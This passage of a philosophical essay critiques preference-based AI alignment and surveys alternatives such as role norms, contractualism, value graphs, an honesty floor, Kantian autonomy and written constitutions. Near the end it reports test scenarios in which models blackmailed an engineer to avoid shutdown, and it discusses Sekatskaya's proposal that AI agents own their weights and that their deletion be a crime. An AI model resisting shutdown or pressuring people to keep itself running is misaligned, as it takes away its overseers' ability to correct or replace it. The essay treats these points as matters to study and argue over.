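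This is a fair answer to the objection that a utility function can only count results, but it makes the defendant's claim to a human judge depend on how much people want human judges. Suppose each trial by a human judge gives the public 500 fewer units of satisfaction than a trial by machine, and the defendant's wish for a human judge is worth 100. Total satisfaction is then higher with the machine. But if the defendant is owed a judge who can answer to him, the public's extra satisfaction may be irrelevant, much as the savings would be if the state could save money by not telling him the charge.

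Preferences about procedures can also change. Tasioulas mentions a 2021 poll in which 51% of Europeans favoured replacing at least some of their members of parliament with AI. A preferentist has to count that as a reason to replace them, provided the respondents meant it and knew what it would involve. Tasioulas sees it as a sign of disillusionment with democracy. He values participation partly because it produces better decisions and partly because it affirms that citizens are free and equal, a status they keep even if they become fed up with politicians.

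Another difficulty is who is in charge. Suppose a machine can predict exactly how a town would vote on whether to build a music school. It can skip the vote if the residents care only about the result, or hold one if they enjoy voting. But people who vote generally expect the result to be binding because they voted for it. If the machine obeys the vote only when it calculates that doing so would best satisfy the residents' preferences, the machine is still making the decision, even if it always happens to obey. The designers could make the vote binding regardless of that calculation. The residents would then decide, but the machine would no longer be maximising the satisfaction of their preferences.

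## What has been proposed instead of preferences

Critics of preferentism have suggested several alternatives to having a machine simply maximise the satisfaction of preferences. Some are accounts of what people owe one another, while others are closer to safety rules.

### Norms for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose replacing preferences with norms that suit the job an AI system does. People already judge one another by such norms. For example, a good librarian finds the book you want, doesn't tell your neighbours what you read and won't help you steal books. On this view, a self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and a general-purpose assistant should act as a good assistant would.

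In their description, a good assistant doesn't assume it knows what its user wants, or that her wishes in one setting carry over to another. It doesn't pretend a hard choice has a best answer. It may put her values ahead of her immediate request, and it lets those values change without manipulating her. It also considers people it doesn't serve. If she is angry and wants to hurt someone, it might try to talk her out of it, and might refuse to do the harm for her.

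The assistant still has to learn its user's preferences to know what to help her with, but the norms determine how it helps. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think developers who use RLHF already work roughly like this, because their annotators judge whether an answer is good of its kind. On their view, developers still need to choose the norms openly.

One proposal is that everyone with a stake in a system should negotiate its norms. It draws on contractualism to explain what would make the result fair. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon, contractualism's best-known recent defender, held that an act is wrong if every set of principles that would allow it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. To decide what is reasonable, he compared people's objections one at a time. Suppose a Christian is to be killed in a Roman arena to entertain a crowd. She can object to a principle that allows the killing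 because she will die, while each spectator can object to a principle that forbids it only because he will miss an afternoon's entertainment. Her objection is far stronger than any of theirs, and because Scanlon does not add the spectators' objections together, the size of the crowd makes no difference. The comparison also gives a reason for forbidding the killing that one could offer to the spectators.

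Comparing people one at a time makes it harder for contractualists to explain why an ambulance should go to five crash victims rather than one when it can't reach all six. Each of the six has the same objection to being left to die. A utilitarian can justify saving the five by adding up the benefits, but contractualists need another argument, and they have suggested some.

The main practical difficulty is that people may not agree. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that agreement is often unnecessary, since groups can use different systems when those systems hardly affect outsiders. Where systems do affect outsiders, they hope people will at least agree on minimal safety standards, and they think designers could sometimes use the norms people would have agreed to if they had negotiated.

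Somebody would then have to work out what people would have agreed to. Neuman (2026), in *Justice After Identity*, suggests that language models might help with a problem like this. A model has learned from the writing of rich and poor people but has no class, race or childhood of its own, so its judgements might resemble those Rawls wanted from people who did not know their place in society. Neuman offers this as a hypothesis to test, and warns that a model might only average the opinions in its training text, or repeat the restrained, inclusive phrases its developers rewarded. If so, its prediction that everyone would accept a norm would be weak evidence that people would actually accept it, and would do even less to show that they ought to.

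### Recording what people care about

In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) propose that machines use thick models of value, which represent people's values together with how those values are connected. A preference ranking can show that a woman puts her health above her career, but not that she does so to be there for her children. A thick model would include her reason, which matters if an assistant suggests a fitness programme that takes up every evening.

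Proponents of thick models of value compare such a model to a grammar, which limits what counts as a sentence without dictating what anyone says. The model similarly limits what counts as a value without listing the correct ones. For instance, designers might count something as a value only if a person regards it as part of living well and not merely as a means to something else. That rule would count friendship as a value but not getting rich.

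Edelman and colleagues' main example is moral graph elicitation, which Oliver Klingefjord and others developed. A language model interviewed people about how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. A preference survey would probably have divided them into those who wanted ChatGPT to recommend the abortion and those who wanted it to advise against it. The model instead asked what they would pay attention to in deciding how to answer her. Some people at first wanted to tell her not to have the abortion because of what the Bible says. On reflection, they paid attention to whether she had a chance to talk to trusted people with more life experience.

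Participants then judged whether someone becomes wiser by following one value instead of another in such a situation. The researchers combined these judgements into a graph to find the values that participants as a whole considered wisest. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value had not won.

That is a remarkable level of acceptance for a question about abortion, but the format affects which answers are kept. Edelman and colleagues treat "follow Biblical teachings" as an ideological statement that the method should look beneath, whereas a devout participant may think that obeying God is what a good life consists of. The interview may have uncovered what she really cared about, or it may have led her to something that nobody else would object to. The graph is also built from participants' judgements of what is wise,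 so it could include shunning a despised minority if most of them thought that wise.

Edelman and colleagues argue persuasively that sticking to preferences doesn't avoid such problems, because designers who collect preferences also rely on a theory of value, usually without stating it. Designers could ask a person to make endlessly many comparisons, so they have to choose which ones to ask about. To find out whether she values integrity, they have to ask about cases such as telling a friend a painful truth, and they couldn't pick out those cases without already having some idea of what integrity is. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge, however, that thick models are still mostly theoretical and that few exist.

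### A floor under disagreement

In *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, Kazeev and Phan (2026) object to negotiated norms because the people negotiating may have bad values. They cite UNICEF's estimates that about 80% of children aged 2 to 14 suffer violent discipline in a given month, and that about 30% of adults think a child needs physical punishment to be brought up properly. A machine that faithfully represented people's values would have to endorse this view wherever it was common.

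One proposal is to set a minimum standard that no user, culture or majority may lower. Under this standard, an AI system should be as competent as possible within the limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. Above that minimum, it should adapt to its users. It can follow their language and customs, and it should set out the range of reasonable views on questions such as how to weigh economic growth against conservation.

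Competence is the quantity to maximise, and the other three requirements restrict how a machine may pursue it. Suppose a runner would train harder if her assistant exaggerated her chances in the marathon. A machine optimised only for results would learn to lie to her, and one that weighed honesty against results might lie if the benefit was large enough. If honesty is a restriction, the machine may choose carefully what to emphasise but may not lie, however much the lie would help. Developers would train for the floor first, test it against external facts, for example by checking forecasts against what happened, and publish each version so that people could challenge it.

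This would probably make a good rule for machines, but it excludes less than Kazeev and Phan want. Throwing condemned people to the lions was lawful in Rome, and an assistant could have helped organise the games competently without saying anything false. The same problem arises when a father asks how to hit his son in one of the more than 130 jurisdictions where this is legal. Kazeev and Phan say competence depends on outcomes, and they mention evidence that hitting children harms them, so a competent assistant might have to tell the father about the harm. But they also let the user's goal determine which outcome counts, and the father's goal may be obedience.

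Their defence of the floor widens the gap. To a possible objection that the floor reflects one culture, they answer that each part of it can be checked against something other than opinion. They say that values such as gender roles have no external check and "must be aggregated". That seems to leave some of the most important moral questions either to the method they reject or to a moral principle that the floor does not contain.

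### A contract with the machines

*Against Coercion* (Sekatskaya, 2026) proposes a contract between humanity and AI systems. Sekatskaya expects advanced systems to be agents that respond to reasons. She argues that an agent that must adopt its makers' values or face deletion has a motive to pretend to share them, so training it to win approval teaches it to say what people want to hear.

Under Sekatskaya's "Synthetic Social Contract", deleting such an agent would be a crime. The agent would own the computing resources it needs and its weights (the numbers developers adjust in training), pay taxes, and be liable for its actions. Sekatskaya thinks cooperation would then serve these agents better than revolt, because they would need human power grids and supply chains, and because each would want protection from the others.

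A bargain of this kind lasts only as long as both sides gain from it. Sekatskaya grants that machines might eventually automate all physical work, and she says no contract can guarantee peace. The deeper problem with treating such a bargain as an account of ethics is that people with nothing to offer have no claim on anybody. The Romans may have gained nothing by sparing the Christian, in which case a contract based on mutual advantage would give them no reason to spare her.

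Sekatskaya also describes a better source of loyalty than self-interest. Most people would refuse to take a pill that would make them stop caring about babies, even for a reward and with no other consequences for themselves, because they care about babies now. She hopes that an AI system with a moral sense might refuse to delete that sense for the same reason. A machine that cared about people in this way would not need the bargain to treat them decently. Without that care, it would have reason to keep the bargain only while it benefited from doing so.

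### Respect for a person's will

Wright would replace preferences with Immanuel Kant's idea of autonomy. Kant used "humanity" for people's capacity to act out of respect for the moral law, and thought it was the basis of their rights. Wright wants machines to interpret what people do as attempts to act autonomously rather than to satisfy preferences.

Wright argues that, on the economic model, her frightened patient's refusal of treatment has to be a mistake that better information would correct. She finds it more plausible that the patient knows she ought to have the treatment but gives in to fear. A Kantian machine would therefore assume that the patient wants to be well, but not that she has secretly chosen the treatment. The arena is an even clearer case for a Kantian, because the crowd uses the Christian merely as a means to its enjoyment.

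Wright states the aim without specifying a program that would achieve it. Designers might start with rules against deceiving people or acting on them without their consent. But it is hard to tell when a refusal expresses someone's will. A delirious man who pulls out his drip and a five-year-old who doesn't want an injection are both refusing treatment, but good doctors don't treat either of them like the frightened patient. Designers would need to build the reason for this difference into a machine. They would also need some other principle for cases where two patients want the only available liver, since respecting both patients doesn't determine which one should get it.

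### Writing the principles down

Designers have to get a machine to follow whatever norms they choose. One method is to write the norms down and train on the text. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, for example, a language model criticises and revises its own answers using a written principle, and the developers then train the model on the revisions. Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude describes how the model should act and why.

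Edelman and colleagues are sceptical of such documents. Suppose an assistant is instructed to be helpful, and a student asks it for the answers to a take-home exam. Giving her the answers would help her pass, refusing would help her learn, and explaining the concepts might do some of both. The word "helpful" doesn't settle which is best. The principles that members of the public helped write for one system included "The AI should be fun". Developers can add a rule after each failure, but a new rule may conflict with the old ones in unforeseen ways.

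Caputo (2026) points out in *Alignment as Jurisprudence* that courts have the same problem with statutes. When earlier cases support several different rulings, a judge has to choose among them by considering things such as justice and policy. She then publishes her reasons, which later judges can use. So vagueness alone is not enough reason to reject written principles. But the law copes with vagueness partly because the losing side can argue, read the judge's reasons and appeal, and a student who gets no help with her exam may not have those options.

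### Teaching Claude why

Anthropic had found that models from several companies would behave very badly in some fictional scenarios, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, May 2026) reports experiments on older Claude models to find out which kinds of training prevent this behaviour and carry over to other situations.

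Training a model on cases like those in the test improved its test score but not its results in separate audits of its behaviour. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June* points out that after such training, a good score no longer indicates good behaviour elsewhere.

A less direct approach worked better. The researchers trained a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas, such as whether to reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or getting around oversight. The user, not the model, faced the dilemma in these conversations, yet the model's own misbehaviour on the test fell to about zero. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories about AI systems behaving well also helped. According to Anthropic's post about the work, also called *Teaching Claude why*, no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has resorted to blackmail in this test, whereas the earlier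 Opus 4 did so up to 96% of the time.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports less encouraging results from training a model on documents that portray AI systems as either aligned or misaligned. The misaligned documents made the model behave worse in settings close to the ones they described, but this effect mostly disappeared after the model was trained to reason. On more realistic tests, the kind of document made little difference.

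These findings are compatible, since some kinds of training carry over to some new situations and developers cannot yet reliably predict which. Kutasov and colleagues' result also fits the earlier point that a bare preference leaves out the reasons for a judgement. Advice on a dilemma usually includes reasons, and a model trained on it may learn something it can apply elsewhere.

But experiments like these measure whether a model behaves as its developers intended. The researchers had already decided that blackmail was misbehaviour. They were right, but the experiment could not have shown that. Suppose a Roman company trained a model to advise people, with reasons, that condemned prisoners have no claim to mercy, and the model then planned the games at which they were killed without hesitation. Its training would have generalised very well. How easy a constitution is to teach doesn't show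 whether it is right.

The score also doesn't show why a model behaves well. Wright thinks a machine can be programmed to do what is right, but can't freely choose to do it because it is right. Some philosophers would disagree, and a blackmail rate of zero is consistent with either view.

### Whether agreement is just another preference

A preferentist may reply that all these proposals reintroduce preferences, because somebody has to accept the role norms, the floor or the constitution, and accepting a norm means preferring it to the alternatives. Kazeev and Phan themselves defend their floor as what people want from AI when they reflect. An example from Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also seems to support the reply. Most users might enjoy a model that writes copyrighted stories, but designers might still give copyright holders a veto. Designers could justify the veto on the grounds that the holders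 could reasonably reject being ignored, or that everyone would prefer the veto if they properly understood its benefits and drawbacks.

The reply succeeds against contracts for mutual advantage. In Sekatskaya's contract, each side accepts the terms because they give it more of what it wants, and the terms would change if its wants or its power did. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues use "contractualist" broadly enough to include bargains like this. Such a bargain still relies on preferences, though the parties negotiate instead of adding their preferences up.

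It is less successful against Scanlon's kind of agreement. Suppose a drummer lives in a block of flats with nine other people. He would like to play at night, but he accepts a rule against it because he doesn't think nine people should lie awake for his hobby. In the block next door, another drummer accepts the same rule because his neighbours have threatened to slash his tyres. Both men prefer accepting the rule to refusing it, so a record of their preferences might look the same. But only the first has agreed for a reason that supports the rule, and the second would have no reason to keep it if the threat disappeared.

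The preferentist can say that the first drummer just prefers fair rules to drumming at night, and in a broad enough sense of "prefer" that is true. But he prefers the rule because he thinks it is fair, not the other way round. If someone showed him that the walls were soundproof, he would conclude that the rule was pointless, whereas nothing comparable would show him that he was wrong to like vanilla.

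She might then point out that the drummer's own reason is about preferences, since his neighbours want to sleep. This is a better reply, and it shows that preferences can be among the reasons for a norm. But suppose the neighbours slept well and wanted to stop him only because they disliked people of his religion. Their preference might be just as strong, but he could reasonably reject a rule based on it. A contractualist has to judge which preferences support a good objection, much as Harsanyi and Dworkin had to judge which to leave out of the sum.

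Contractualism depends heavily on what "reasonable" means. If a reasonable objection is simply one that counts morally, contractualism is circular, and a preferentist can fairly complain that it explains nothing. A contractualist can answer that we can compare particular objections before we know which act is wrong. We can see that dying is worse than missing a show, or that losing sleep every night is worse than having to practise at noon. This works well in clear cases. Where people disagree about which objection is stronger, contractualists have to argue about it like everyone else.

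### The less presumptuous choice

The best argument for preferences may be that they require less expertise of designers. Tasioulas accuses AI scientists of overestimating how far their expertise extends. A preferentist can use the same point against Tasioulas's allies, because an engineer who asks people what they want claims less expertise than one who writes down what a good assistant would refuse to do. An assistant that follows preferences can help one user plan a church wedding and another leave the church without taking a view about God. If a company writes a mistaken norm into its assistant, every user gets the same mistake, and most of them had no part in choosing the norm.

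Kazeev and Phan's floor shows that the worry is real. They want AI systems to resist some very widely held views. By their count, for example, most people reject homosexuality in countries that together have well over two billion adults. When critics object that the floor lacks democratic legitimacy, they reply that majorities have often been wrong. That is true, but people who write floors and constitutions can also be wrong, and fewer people can correct them.

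This argument is strong for choices that mainly affect the person who makes them. If a man wants to spend his savings on a pilgrimage, his assistant should help him book it, perhaps after checking that he knows what it costs. The argument is much weaker when someone else bears the consequences. An assistant that helps a father hit his son isn't neutral between them. The designers could include the boy's preferences too, but then they would have to decide how much those count, and they would no longer be neutral either.

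Even with one user, following preferences may be less neutral than it seems. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model a population in which everyone has a personal assistant. The assistant keeps an estimate, M, of its user's values, V, and updates it as she changes. Because she relies on the assistant, it also draws her values towards its estimate, by

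α(M − V)

at each step, where α is the strength of its influence. Suppose her values have moved from 0 to 10 on some scale, while the estimate has only reached 4. If α is 0.1, the assistant pulls her back by 0.6 at the next step. In the model, strong and unchanging influence of this kind can leave people with values that no longer suit their circumstances. Tomašev and colleagues assume the pull and do not measure it, so the model doesn't show how large the effect is in real life. But it does show how an assistant designed only to respect a woman's values could make it harder for her to change them.

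Humility about ethics is still a good reason to build assistants that defer to their users in many matters. A Kantian could accept it, and so could Zhi-Xuan and colleagues. But it is a moral reason, based on the belief that designers shouldn't impose their own morality on people who reasonably disagree. Someone who believes this would presumably still believe it if most people wanted designers to impose their morality, and in that case she couldn't defend her view by saying that it satisfied the most preferences.
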